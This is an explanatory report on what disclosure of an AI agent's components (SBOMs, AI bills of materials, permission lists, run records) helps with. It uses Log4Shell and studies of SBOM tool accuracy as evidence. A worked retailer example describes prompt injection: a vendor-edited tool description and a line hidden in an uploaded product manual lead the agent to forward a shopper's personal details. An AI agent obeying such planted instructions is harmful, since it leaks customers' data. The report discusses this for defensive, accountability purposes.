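# What disclosure of an AI agent's components helps incident response and accountability

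## What an AI agent is made of and who needs to know

An AI agent is an AI system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying out a refund. A company that wants an agent typically rents a model from one firm, downloads libraries that volunteers maintain, connects tools that another firm runs, and adds its own instructions, data and passwords. A component is any part that someone supplies separately or can change separately. When an agent does damage, the people responding may not have a list of its components.

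Composition disclosure means telling someone outside the team that built a system what its components are. For ordinary software, this usually takes the form of a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a product's components and how they depend on one another. Governments now want something similar for AI. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from seven large economies, published a voluntary list of what an AI inventory should contain. That same year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in 13 other countries updated their baseline for software in general, CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

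According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's introduction to the G7 list, an AI inventory works by "reducing response times to vulnerabilities and security breaches". CISA makes a similar claim for SBOMs, but neither agency gives a measurement. SBOMs have been around long enough that one can check the claim for ordinary software. Agents are a harder case, because an agent can do a lot of harm even when all its libraries are up to date.

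### A retailer's support agent

In an invented example, an online retailer sells kitchen goods and lets small brands sell through its site. The retailer uses a customer-support agent, so it is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. The company that supplies the model is the provider.

A shopper writes to a retailer's AI agent that a kettle arrived cracked. The retailer's orchestration library, the software that runs the agent's loop, joins the message to the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer or provider gives a model before any user writes) and sends both to a model on the provider's servers. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The library passes that request to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, then adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The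 model next requests the returns policy, which is in a document store, and then a refund of $35. The retailer lets the agent refund up to $100 without human approval, so the refund goes through. The model then requests a confirmation email, which a second MCP server sends. The exchange takes five calls to the model, including one for the closing reply to the shopper.

| Part | Who supplies it | How it can change |
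|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which the retailer calls by a general name | Model provider | The provider points the name at a new version |
| System prompt | Retailer | An employee edits the text |
| Orchestration library | Open-source project | The retailer installs a new release |
| Transitive dependencies: components the library brings in and the retailer never chose | Dozens of other projects | A fresh install pulls in different versions |
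| MCP server for orders and refunds | Retailer's own engineers | They deploy new code |
| MCP server for email | Outside vendor, which hosts it | The vendor changes the code or the tool descriptions |
| Document store with policies and product manuals | Retailer and the brands | Anyone with upload rights adds a file |
| Credentials for the order and email systems | Retailer's administrators | An administrator widens or renews them |
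| Refund limit | Retailer's finance team | Someone changes a setting |

Three of these parts can change without the retailer doing anything: the hosted model, the email server, and the document store, where a brand can add a file. This is a problem for any scheme that ties a new inventory to a new software release. CISA acknowledges that hosted software in general changes so often that a new inventory for each change could overwhelm both the company that sends it and the company that receives it.

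Researchers usually divide agents up differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) names six parts: the foundation model, a planning module, memory, a tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the runtime that ties them together. This division is sensible for thinking about attacks but less suited to disclosure. The retailer doesn't buy a separate planning module, because the planning happens inside the model and the library's loop. The refund limit, which determines how much money a mistake can cost, isn't listed as a separate part. For disclosure, it is more useful to divide the parts as the table does, by who supplied them and who can change them.

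The email server resembles an ordinary software package, but its vendor could change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a sentence. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that an MCP server gives the agent tool names, plain-language descriptions and lists of parameters, which directly affect what the agent plans and which tools it calls. If the vendor edited the description of the "send" tool to recommend copying every message to an archive address, the model might well comply, and the version number of the retailer's installed software would not change.

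### What an inventory records

For each component, an SBOM lists a name, a version, a producer, at least one identifier, and the component's dependencies. The identifier is a standard name that a program can look up in a vulnerability database, while the ordinary name is for human readers. One common kind of identifier, the Package URL, combines the registry, package name and version in a single string.

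The inventory's dependency links let a responder trace a flaw in an obscure component to the agent that relies on it. Suppose the orchestration library relies on a web package, which relies on a small program for reading compressed files, and someone finds a serious flaw in that program. Even if nobody at the retailer has heard of the program, a responder with a good SBOM can search for its identifier and follow the links up to the support agent. CISA wants inventories to cover transitive dependencies for this reason, and also so that recipients can conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the component is missing from the list. The second use is more demanding because the conclusion is only as reliable as the inventory is complete.

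Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are widely used. They fix which fact goes in which field, so that the retailer's scanner can read an inventory that the email vendor's tool wrote. Both now cover much more than software packages. The specification from SPDX (2024) includes fields for AI models and datasets, and a draft that SPDX (2026) released for testing adds services, hardware and operations. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software-security nonprofit, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) makes its version 1.7 a formal standard. A format only supplies the fields, so someone still has to fill them in.

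An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to models, datasets and other AI parts. Official documents tend to call it an "SBOM for AI", and the CycloneDX term is "ML-BOM". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 argument that AI is software, so models and the data they depend on belong in the software inventory. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group likewise treats its AI fields as an addition to the ordinary SBOM. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to the SPDX fields for people who have to produce an AIBOM.

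OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* includes a filled-in entry for Qwen-7B, a model that anyone can download from the sharing site Hugging Face. The entry lists the component's type as a machine-learning model, its manufacturer as Alibaba Cloud, and its supplier as Hugging Face. The version is a 40-character commit hash that identifies one exact state of the model's files, so two engineers whose hashes match can be confident they mean the same model.

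The retailer cannot write such an entry because it receives only answers from the provider's servers, never the model's files, and the name it calls may refer to a different model next month. CISA tells authors who have no access to a file to mark its hash "unknown". The inventory could therefore give only a name and a producer for the component that makes all the agent's choices.

### What the inventory leaves to other documents

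Suppose the agent emails a shopper's home address and order history to a stranger. The AIBOM lists the email server and its vendor, so the retailer can use it to find out whom to call, but not what happened. Three other kinds of document are relevant to that question, and people sometimes use "transparency" for all of them.

A model card describes how a model behaves and what its developer intends it for. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with an AIBOM, which records supply-chain facts in a machine-readable form. An AIBOM in the OWASP CycloneDX format can include the model card in the model's entry. A card might warn that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents. That warning would be useful before deployment, but after an incident it could at most suggest a possible cause.

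A permission list sets out what each tool or credential allows an agent to read, change, send or spend. The retailer's list would show that the email tool can write to any address without human approval. Dutta and Moharir (2026) argue in *AgentRiskBOM* that existing inventories leave out this information. For example, a dependency list may show that an agent uses a browser library but not whether it can email outsiders without approval. They propose recording such facts in a separate document that refers to the SBOM and AIBOM without replacing them.

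Their comparison scores document types on 16 capabilities, giving their own design 14 points, an SBOM 1 and an AIBOM 1.5. These scores shouldn't carry much weight, because 13 of the 16 capabilities are things like approval rules and credential scope, on which the new design scores full marks and every older type scores zero. The choice of capabilities therefore largely determines the result. The gap exists regardless of the scores, since a retailer could provide a flawless SBOM that doesn't disclose the refund limit. The standards bodies seem to agree. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes a planned version with room for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval, as well as what testers or monitors have seen it do.

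A run record is the stored log of the inputs, model calls, tool calls, approvals and results from one agent run. It is the only one of the four documents that records what happened on Tuesday. It might show that the agent had opened a product manual from one of the brands, that the manual contained a line telling it to forward the customer's details, and that the next tool call forwarded them. Dutta and Moharir do not try to replace such logs. Their document records what logging the agent has, which is useful to an investigator, who would still need to read the logs to find out what happened.

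### Who asks, and how soon

The leaked address calls for both incident response and accountability. Incident response means finding the affected systems, containing the harm and repairing the fault. Accountability means explaining what happened, notifying those affected, assigning responsibility and, where warranted, imposing a sanction.

The jobs overlap, but they require different standards of evidence. A responder can act on a decent guess. If the email server looks suspicious, the retailer can revoke its credential now and find out later whether that was necessary. Someone who assigns blame needs evidence that the other side can examine and dispute, and that will still exist months later. The jobs can also conflict, because an engineer who wipes and reinstalls the agent on Tuesday night may contain the incident but destroy the only copy of the run record.

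Four audiences want the facts: responders at the deployer, business customers, the people harmed, and regulators such as a data-protection authority. Here, the business customers are the brands whose orders the agent handles, and the people harmed include the shopper whose address went to a stranger. The retailer is also a business customer of the email vendor and will have its own questions.

Writers of inventory formats have mostly written for technical readers. SPDX's description of its AI profile lists developers, data scientists and system administrators among its users. Dutta and Moharir write for security reviewers, platform engineers, governance teams and incident responders. A document that serves those readers well may be nearly useless to the shopper.

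So a sensible test for any proposed disclosure is to ask which question it answers, who needs the answer, and how soon. The closest match in the technical literature is a table in which Dutta and Moharir pair six review questions with the fields that would answer them. For example, they pair "Could an incident be reconstructed?" with logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieved documents and approvals. The table does not include who needs each answer or by when, and both matter. For the leaked address, the full test might give the following results. The times are rough guesses, not legal deadlines.

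| Who asks | Question | How soon | Facts that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's responders | Which of our agents use this email server, and how do we cut it off? | Within the hour | Inventory entry for the server; the credential it uses |
| A brand on the site | Did the agent send out our customers' data too? | Within a day or two | Run records for that brand's orders |
| The shopper | What did the stranger receive, and who will put it right? | Within days | Run record of one conversation; the name of the responsible company |
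| Regulator | Who could have prevented this, and are other companies at risk? | Weeks or months | Preserved run records; the permissions and system prompt as they stood on Tuesday; the suppliers' names |

The same fact can pass this test for one audience and fail it for another. The exact version of a library three levels down in the dependencies could save a responder a night's work, but the shopper has no use for it. Timing matters just as much. A run record that the email vendor releases after six weeks may settle the regulator's case, but it comes too late to help contain the leak. A thorough inventory can also include facts that nobody on the list would ask for. OWASP CycloneDX, for example, has fields for the energy and cooling water used to train a model. An environmental auditor might want those figures, but they would not help anybody dealing with the leaked address.

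## Finding affected systems: what inventories did in Log4Shell and later emergencies

A responder can't fix or isolate a faulty component without knowing which systems contain it. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free library for Java programs, forced most large organisations to search their systems for the library in the same week. There is a detailed public record of how they searched and whether SBOMs helped.

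### A library inside other software

Programs use Log4j to keep logs. If a shopper fails to log in to an online store, the store's software can pass a line of text to Log4j, which saves it for the engineers. In 2013, the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a feature called JNDI lookup, which let a line of text include an instruction to fetch something from another server. Log4j didn't properly check where the instruction came from. An attacker could type such an instruction into the login box, the store would log that text with the failed attempt, and Log4j would then download the attacker's program and run it. Security researchers called the flaw Log4Shell.

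An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4Shell flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before the maintainers released a fixed version. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was recording 400 exploitation attempts per second, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board was a panel of US officials and industry specialists that President Biden set up to study major cyber incidents.

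Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, because the Apache Software Foundation gives the library away and does not track who takes it. Other developers had built it into thousands of packages, and the people who used those packages often did not know it was there. VentureBeat's *Why you need a software bill of materials* (2022) cites Google research that found a vulnerable version of Log4j among the dependencies of more than 8% of packages on Maven Central, a large public registry of Java packages. Only a fifth of those packages declared it directly. In the rest, about 28,000 packages, Log4j was a transitive dependency, so an engineer who checked only the libraries a team had chosen would have missed it.

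Responders also needed to know the version of each copy of Log4j. After the first fix, researchers reported more flaws, and by the end of December the maintainers had released three further versions. A team that had upgraded every copy on 11 December had to find them all again.

### What the Review Board found

The Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals through interviews and written requests. It spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j, although the Board noted that SBOMs are in theory meant for this.

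FedScoop's *DHS board*, a news story about the review, extends the finding to all of the nearly 80 organisations. The Board applied it only to the groups that represented SBOM users. This is still a bad result for SBOMs, because those groups were the most likely to know of a success.

The Board blamed the state of SBOMs at the time. Different producers filled in the fields differently, so a program that could read one company's inventory might misread another's, and recipients had little automation for using inventories. Many entries also lacked version information. If an entry lists "Log4j" without a version, a responder knows where to look, but someone still has to check whether the system has the flaw.

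Few organisations had much of an inventory to search. The Linux Foundation's *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) and Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that 47% of organisations surveyed in late 2021 were using SBOMs. In a separate survey of 428 IT and security leaders that December, covered by the technology site Network King, only 18% had complete SBOMs. Both figures can be true, because a company may use SBOMs for some products and not others. The Linux Foundation's respondents also named support for compliance and reporting as the main benefit of receiving SBOMs. If a company collects inventories for its auditors, its security team may not think to use them in an emergency, or may not have access to them.

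The Board found that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j. They had processes for tracking their machines and software, and could quickly get people from different departments working together. To find copies of it, they combined scanners, monitoring software on individual computers and scripts that they or their suppliers had written. At some organisations, penetration testers (people who attack a company's systems with its permission) also probed parts of the network by hand.

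Israel's National Cyber Directorate told the Board that it had combined scanner results with data from internet providers and a configuration management database, a record of an organisation's systems and how they are set up. This database is a different kind of inventory from an SBOM, and responders need both. Once an SBOM shows that version 3 of a product contains Log4j, they can use the database to find which servers run version 3 and whom to call about them. Gonda Lamberink of Fortress Information Security, which sells SBOM analysis tools, similarly told SC Media, a security news site, that an SBOM is "just the list of ingredients" and that companies had to build it into their asset management.

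Many organisations had to wait for vendors to tell them whether software they had bought was affected. CISA tried to speed this up by publishing a list of vulnerable products on 13 December, to which outside researchers contributed. The list showed buyers which products were affected without disclosing what else was in them. Suppliers can now provide the same information in a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a product.

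One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 staff hours on Log4j, or about 16 people working full time for a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board doesn't divide that figure into searching, testing and upgrading, so we can't tell how many hours a good inventory would have saved. To improve inventories, the Board recommended that developers start shipping software bills of materials (SBOMs) with their software and that the government consider requiring them from its vendors.

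The review's evidence is limited because participation was voluntary, the review lasted only 90 days, and the Board said it had not reached some sectors, including medical devices. It also covers SBOMs as they were in 2021 and early 2022, and the tools have improved since. The review is good evidence that SBOMs contributed little to the Log4Shell response, but weaker evidence about what they would contribute today.

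### Testimony and official claims

Anchore, which sells software for storing and searching SBOMs, gives a much more favourable account. Josh Bressers, its vice-president of security, described a customer that kept SBOMs for all its infrastructure in Anchore's product. When Log4Shell became public, he said, the customer ran one command, and "literally in five minutes they knew where every instance of log4j was".

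The time is believable, since searching stored inventories is an ordinary database lookup. The claim that the customer found every instance is harder to judge, because the command could only find copies in systems that someone had already recorded. Bressers gave the example of a company whose application teams might track all of their own software and still miss a critical flaw in the program that directs web traffic to it, because another team installed that program. The retailer in the earlier example would have the same problem with its email server, which the vendor hosts and the retailer can't scan.

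The five minutes also exclude creating the inventories beforehand and everything the customer had to do afterwards. Anchore doesn't name the customer, so outsiders can't ask about either. A vendor will naturally choose a customer for whom the product worked well. The testimony can establish that a fast search was possible in 2021 for at least one well-prepared organisation, but not how common this was or how much sooner the customer was safe.

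*Hunting for Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2022), a supplier's case study, describes a company that had no SBOMs for most of its applications and expected to need two to three months just to find Log4j. The company, one of the 100 largest in the US by revenue, had millions of devices and programs to check and made this estimate at the start of the crisis. The Anchore figure is how long one query took, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of having an SBOM.

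CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), which agencies from 15 countries signed, nonetheless states that organisations with SBOMs "were able to report a relatively straightforward and efficient response" to Log4Shell. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's review, though both could be true if the successes came from organisations that the Board never heard from. CISA names none of them. The document's three references cover a format for security advisories, secure development and VEX, and none is a study of response times.

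In the 2026 baseline, CISA and its partners went further, writing that organisations that check SBOMs for a newly reported flaw respond "significantly" faster than those without SBOMs. They cited no study for this, and their references are mostly technical standards and specifications. The claim may well be right, but readers can't tell how much time SBOMs save.

According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Sonatype's *10th Annual State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024) reports that projects using SBOMs to manage their open-source dependencies fixed flaws 264 days (almost nine months) sooner. Sonatype sells tools for this kind of work, and even if its figure is accurate, faster searching probably explains little of the difference. The very large company in the case study expected its search to take three months at most, and a single software project has far less to search. The projects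 with SBOMs probably differ in other ways, such as having maintainers who pay more attention to security.

Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose one company has ten security engineers, an up-to-date list of its servers, automatic upgrades and SBOMs, and another has none of these. If the first recovers from an emergency in two days and the second takes two weeks, the SBOMs may explain most of the difference or hardly any of it. The Board's description of the best responders suggests that this is a real problem, because well-organised companies with good technical staff are also the most likely to keep SBOMs.

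To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without SBOMs, or have one organisation use SBOMs to search a random half of its systems and search the other half without them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a systematic review of the research, found that several papers mention using SBOMs to manage vulnerabilities but don't analyse this in detail. Comparing how much damage organisations suffered wouldn't work for Log4Shell, because the Board learned of no significant attacks and many organisations did not collect data on attempts to exploit the flaw.

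### Later emergencies

In September 2024, researchers began hinting on Twitter at a critical flaw that affected Linux systems by default. They did not name the component, and the public vulnerability databases had no entry for the flaw yet. Others in the field worked out that the component was CUPS, which handles printing. A scanner that looks for known flaws has nothing to match at this stage, but anyone who can guess the component's name can search an inventory for it, which could give a team a head start of days. In a later webinar, Anchore demonstrated such a search by running one command against thousands of stored SBOMs to list the software images that contained CUPS. However, Anchore gives no example of an organisation that searched this way during the emergency.

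An SBOM would not have helped anyone discover the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, because the malicious release would have appeared in the inventory as an ordinary new version. Sonatype describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of the library's sole maintainer and then hid malicious code in its test files. Someone found the code by chance, days before the major Linux distributions would have included it.

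An SBOM could help once the news about XZ Utils was out. Most organisations did not have the bad release, but they needed to confirm that quickly and reliably, which only a complete inventory allows. Sonatype does not describe how any organisation searched for XZ Utils, so the case does not show how long a search took.

With a malicious release, a team also needs to know whether it ever used the component. A build server might download a bad version on Monday and a clean one on Wednesday. Its inventory on Thursday would list only the clean version, even though the malicious code could have stolen passwords in between. Anchore recommends keeping old SBOMs of build systems for this reason, and notes that they take up very little space compared with the software itself.

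### How much time a faster search saves

Responding to a software flaw takes five steps: learning about it, finding the affected systems, assessing which ones are in danger, fixing them, and confirming that the fix worked. If the steps happen one after another, the total response time is the sum of their times. Suppose a company takes 1 hour to learn of a flaw, 72 to find the affected systems, 24 to assess them, 48 to fix them and 12 to confirm the fix, for a total of 157 hours. If a good inventory cuts the second step to 1 hour, the total falls by 45%, to 86 hours.

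The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. This table shows the result when another step is slow or the search was already quick.

| Case | Learn | Locate | Assess | Fix | Confirm | Total hours | Total if locating takes 1 hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 72 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 157 | 86 | 45% |
| Team hears of the flaw after 8 days | 192 | 72 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 348 | 277 | 20% |
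| Fix takes 60 days | 1 | 72 | 24 | 1,440 | 12 | 1,549 | 1,478 | 5% |
| Small company with one system to check | 1 | 2 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 87 | 86 | 1% |

BetaNews' *One in eight open source downloads have known and avoidable risks* reports a survey in which only 28% of organisations learned of new flaws within a day, and 29% took more than a week. An SBOM could help here too, but only if the company has software that automatically compares each newly published flaw with its stored inventories.

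Assessing whether a system is exploitable is mostly a separate problem from finding it. Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov (2026), in *Propagation Model for SSC attacks*, tried four open-source SBOM tools on three projects, using Log4j as the test case. The tools could show that a vulnerable version was present, but none could show whether the application ever ran the vulnerable code or whether an attacker's text could reach it. Someone would still have to work that out for each system on the list.

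Fixing is often the slowest step. In the BetaNews survey, 36% of organisations needed more than a week to fix a flaw. When the flaw is in a transitive dependency, the company may also have to wait for other projects to release updates. If the orchestration library behind a support agent relies on a web package that relies on Log4j, the retailer may have to wait for the web package's maintainers to release an update, and then for the orchestration library's maintainers to do the same. Sonatype found that in 2024 several open-source projects took more than 300 days on average to update a vulnerable dependency. With a 300-day wait in the original example, a perfect inventory would shorten the response by about 1%.

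The history of Log4j since 2021 suggests that slow or neglected upgrades are a large part of the problem. Almost three years after the flaw became public, Sonatype reported that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Grgic and colleagues cite about the same share for 2025, or roughly 39 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Some developers may not have known that their software included Log4j, which an inventory could have shown, but safe versions had been available for years. Grgic and colleagues also note that even organisations with complete SBOMs struggled after Log4Shell, because so much of their software depended on the library and they could not easily update it.

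Adding up the steps undervalues a fast search, because a responder who has located a vulnerable system can often protect it before a fix exists. With Log4j, some teams deleted the file that contained the vulnerable code, and others disconnected the affected machines. If containing the flaw takes 2 hours once the team has located it, the company in the original example is exposed for 75 hours without a good inventory and 4 hours with one, even if the permanent fix is two months away. The advantage shrinks if the team can protect everything at once without searching, for instance by filtering suspicious text out of all incoming web traffic. Many teams did this, but the filters left the flaw in place.

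The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A retailer with one support agent already knows where its email server is in use, so an inventory would save it almost no time. A company where forty teams have each built an agent might spend days asking them which ones use the server. With a list of which agents use the server and which credentials they hold, it could revoke those credentials within minutes.

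## Checking that an inventory is complete

When responders search inventories for a faulty component, they mostly want to rule systems out, because most systems usually don't contain it. If an inventory doesn't list the component, they infer that the flaw doesn't affect that system. This is also the riskiest inference they draw from an inventory, because if the component was wrongly omitted, nobody checks the affected system. A component listed by mistake only leads someone to waste an hour checking a healthy system.

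Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and 300 of them contain the faulty component. Its inventories have a recall of 80%, meaning they list 80% of the components present. A search of the inventories finds 240 systems. Of the 760 systems that don't list the component, 60 still contain it, or about 1 in 13. If recall rises to 95%, 15 of the 715 systems that don't list the component contain it, or about 1 in 48.

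This calculation assumes that every component is equally likely to be missing. In practice, omissions come in blocks, because a tool that can't read one file misses everything in it. An inventory with 80% recall overall might therefore list one component on every system that has it and miss another entirely.

### Where a tool gets its list

The retailer's engineers write a project file that names the orchestration library and allows a range of versions, say from 1.2 up to 2.0. A package manager, the program that downloads libraries, picks a version and everything that version needs, then records the exact versions in a lock file. A build turns the code into a finished program. An SBOM tool can work from the project file, the lock file or the finished program, and each gives a different list.

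| Source | What a tool can find there | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | Components the developers chose | Transitive dependencies, and often exact versions |
| Lock file | Exact versions of everything the package manager selected | Code that someone copied in by hand |
| Build | Components the build fetched and used | Components that someone adds afterwards |
| Finished program | What the company ships, sometimes including copied code | Components whose names the build removed |

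Gym, an OpenAI library for training AI by trial and error, shows how much an inventory can depend on the file used to generate it. Gym's project file lists 15 dependencies. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) ran two popular free tools, Syft and Trivy, on that file. Each tool listed only five dependencies because it skipped those without an exact version. The researchers then made a lock file for Gym, and both tools listed 32.

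Tools also differ on whether they list development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test software but don't ship. A list without them may be complete enough for a responder who wants to know whether attackers can exploit the shipped product, but it would be badly incomplete for one searching for a malicious package that has been stealing passwords from build servers.

### Precision, recall and overlap

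Precision, the counterpart to recall, is the share of listed components that are really present. Suppose a program has 120 components and a tool lists 100, of which 90 are really present. The tool's precision is 90/100, or 90%, and its recall is 90/120, or 75%.

Both measures require a correct list of the program's components, which can take days of work to produce for a single program. Many researchers instead compare two tools' lists and calculate their overlap, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If lists of 100 and 90 components share 50, there are 140 different components in all, so the overlap is 50/140, or 36%.

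Low overlap between two tools' lists means that at least one list is wrong or that the tools count different things, but it doesn't show which tool to trust. High overlap is only weak evidence that the lists are complete, because two tools that read the same file may miss the same components.

### How far tools differ

According to the technology news site TechInformed, Balliu and colleagues ran six tools on 26 open-source Java projects in 2023 and found that the tools could produce different lists for the same project. Zhou and colleagues note that the lists could differ even between two official CycloneDX tools.

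In 2024, Yu, Song and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*. They ran Syft, Trivy, Microsoft's SBOM Tool and GitHub's built-in tool on 7,876 projects in nine programming languages. They had no correct inventories to check the results against, so they measured how much the tools' lists of component names and versions overlapped. For most projects, the overlap was low between every pair of tools.

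They then read the tools' source code to find out why. Syft and Trivy silently dropped any dependency without an exact version, and only 46% of the dependencies in the most common type of Python project file had one. About 74% of Python dependencies were transitive, so project files didn't mention them. If both figures hold for the same project, a tool that reads only the project file and drops entries without exact versions would list about 12% of the dependencies. Relying on the project file alone was common, since 93% of the Python projects had no lock file.

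The four tools also used their own code to read dependency files, and this code didn't handle everything that a package manager accepts. Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this difference, which they call parser confusion, by writing a dependency file that the package manager reads correctly but an SBOM tool misreads. The package manager then installs a malicious component that doesn't appear in the inventory. A company could unknowingly send its customers an SBOM that omits this component.

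These results describe tools about three years old, and some details have changed. Trivy, for example, can now read the lock files of Yarn and pnpm, two common JavaScript package managers. The overall disagreement has persisted. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects in October 2024 and repeated the test with new versions a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in all.

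| Language | Average agreement between tools, 2024 | Average agreement between tools, 2025 | Average agreement between a tool's 2024 and 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7.84% | 6.77% | 51.62% |
| Java | 12.77% | 8.70% | 52.61% |
| Python | 10.09% | 8.42% | 46.96% |

The agreement score is usually higher than overlap because it divides the number of shared components by the length of the longer list, rather than by the number of distinct components across both lists. Lists of 100 and 90 components that share 50 would have an agreement score of 50% and an overlap of 36%.

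The averages include comparisons with ScanCode, a tool that found no dependencies in a later accuracy test. Half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half listed only ScanCode. But leaving ScanCode out of the 2024 results raises the averages only to about 10% for C and C++, 16% for Java and 13% for Python. Some pairs of tools agreed much more often. Syft and cdxgen, the official CycloneDX tool, agreed on 64% of Java components.

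Measured agreement between tools also depends on the rule for matching components. Wang and colleagues counted two entries as a match only if they had the same name and sufficiently similar versions or identifiers. When they matched on names alone, agreement between Microsoft's tool and ORT rose from 3% to 76% for C and C++. For most pairs of tools, though, agreement changed by a few percentage points or less, so most of the disagreement is about which components are present.

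The last column of the table implies that a company that updates its SBOM tool may find that about half of its list has changed, although its software hasn't. If it compares inventories from before and after the update to find out when a component was added, it could easily get the wrong date.

To build a reference list for judging which tools were right, Wang and colleagues traced 660 dependencies through the dependency files and code of 100 real Python projects, and had two people check every entry. Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico had used ten projects built for the purpose in an earlier study of why tools make mistakes in Python. Artificial projects help isolate causes because researchers know exactly what they contain, but they can't show how often each mistake occurs in real software.

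The best recall was 58.5%, from a GitHub tool that worked on only 36 of the projects. Cdxgen reached 43%, and the remaining tools that found anything scored between 12% and 24%. In the example of 1,000 systems, a tool with 58.5% recall would miss about 125 of the 300 affected systems. Precision was also poor for most tools, but that result is weaker evidence because the reference list concentrated on dependencies that were evident in each project. A tool could therefore be marked wrong for correctly listing a less evident one.

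The problem seems to extend well beyond these samples. Gehrke (2026) presented the largest collection so far, with 468,550 SBOMs from 93,445 open-source projects, some downloaded from GitHub and others made with Syft and Trivy. The three sources listed different dependencies and differed in how they recorded which component depends on which. A responder who follows those links from a faulty library up to an agent could therefore reach different answers with different tools.

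### Why the lists differ

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested Syft, Trivy and cdxgen on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They generated a new lock file for each project and measured how many of the components in that file each tool listed.

| Tool | JavaScript components listed | Rust components listed |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
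| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

The low JavaScript scores come mainly from development dependencies, which Syft and Trivy often leave out. In one project that used the package manager npm, Syft listed all 2,249 components that the project ships but none of its 4,930 development dependencies. It listed both kinds in full in two other projects, which used Yarn and pnpm. Two years earlier, Yu and colleagues had described Syft as including development dependencies, so even an accurate description of a tool can become outdated.

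Some omissions resulted from errors or crude rules, such as cdxgen's skipping any lock file in a folder called "examples". But Prado and colleagues conclude that most differences result from design choices, because SPDX and CycloneDX specify how to describe a component but not which components to list. They propose that every entry state whether the component is for production, development or testing, so that readers can filter the list. This seems better than having each tool decide silently what to include, and it would take little work, since lock files often contain the information already.

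A tool can also list a component in a form that a search won't find. One project used a modified copy of the library React DOM under the original's name. Syft recorded the copy's real name, while Trivy and cdxgen recorded "react-dom". A responder searching for the real name would miss the copy in two of the three inventories. For another component, Trivy gave the version as 0.1.3, cdxgen gave a 40-character commit hash and Syft gave a web address. A program that looks for "all versions before 0.2" could use only Trivy's entry.

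### Would lock files alone solve it?

In November 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed that SBOM tools treat lock files as their only authoritative source. They collected 2,414 projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, made new lock files where they could, and ran Syft and Trivy on them. The two tools produced identical lists for every project, and both matched the reference list exactly.

The agreement between the tools is meaningful, and striking given the earlier comparisons. Their perfect accuracy is much less informative because the reference list was the lock file itself. The test shows that both tools can copy a lock file correctly, but not whether the lock file contained everything in the software. The sample was also lopsided. Rust, which has a single official package manager and very orderly lock files, supplied 87% of the components, while Python supplied less than 1%.

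Prado and colleagues found that the agreement doesn't extend to JavaScript. All the tools they tested had lock files to read, but Trivy listed a third of the components and cdxgen listed nearly all. Even in Rust, Trivy scored well below the perfect score that Zhou and colleagues reported, although the two studies used different projects and tool versions. A lock file records which versions the package manager chose, but someone still has to decide whether the inventory should include development dependencies.

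Many projects don't have a lock file, and making one later often fails. Zhou and colleagues were able to generate one for 96% of the Rust projects that lacked it, 76% of the Ruby projects, 55% of the PHP projects and only 19% of the Python projects. The Python figure is low partly because they used a single package manager, Poetry, and they suggest other tools that would handle more projects. The low figure is still a concern for agents, since so much AI software is written in Python.

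The popular tools do very badly without a lock file. When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs for the JavaScript and Rust projects, and cdxgen listed only 3.2% of the Rust components. An empty inventory is dangerous if a program searches it automatically, because the program will report that the system doesn't contain the faulty component even when it does.

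Even if a company manages to generate a lock file after the build, the file records what the package manager would install at that later date, which may not be what it installed when the company built the agent. Companies therefore need to save the lock file from each build, for the same reason they should keep old SBOMs.

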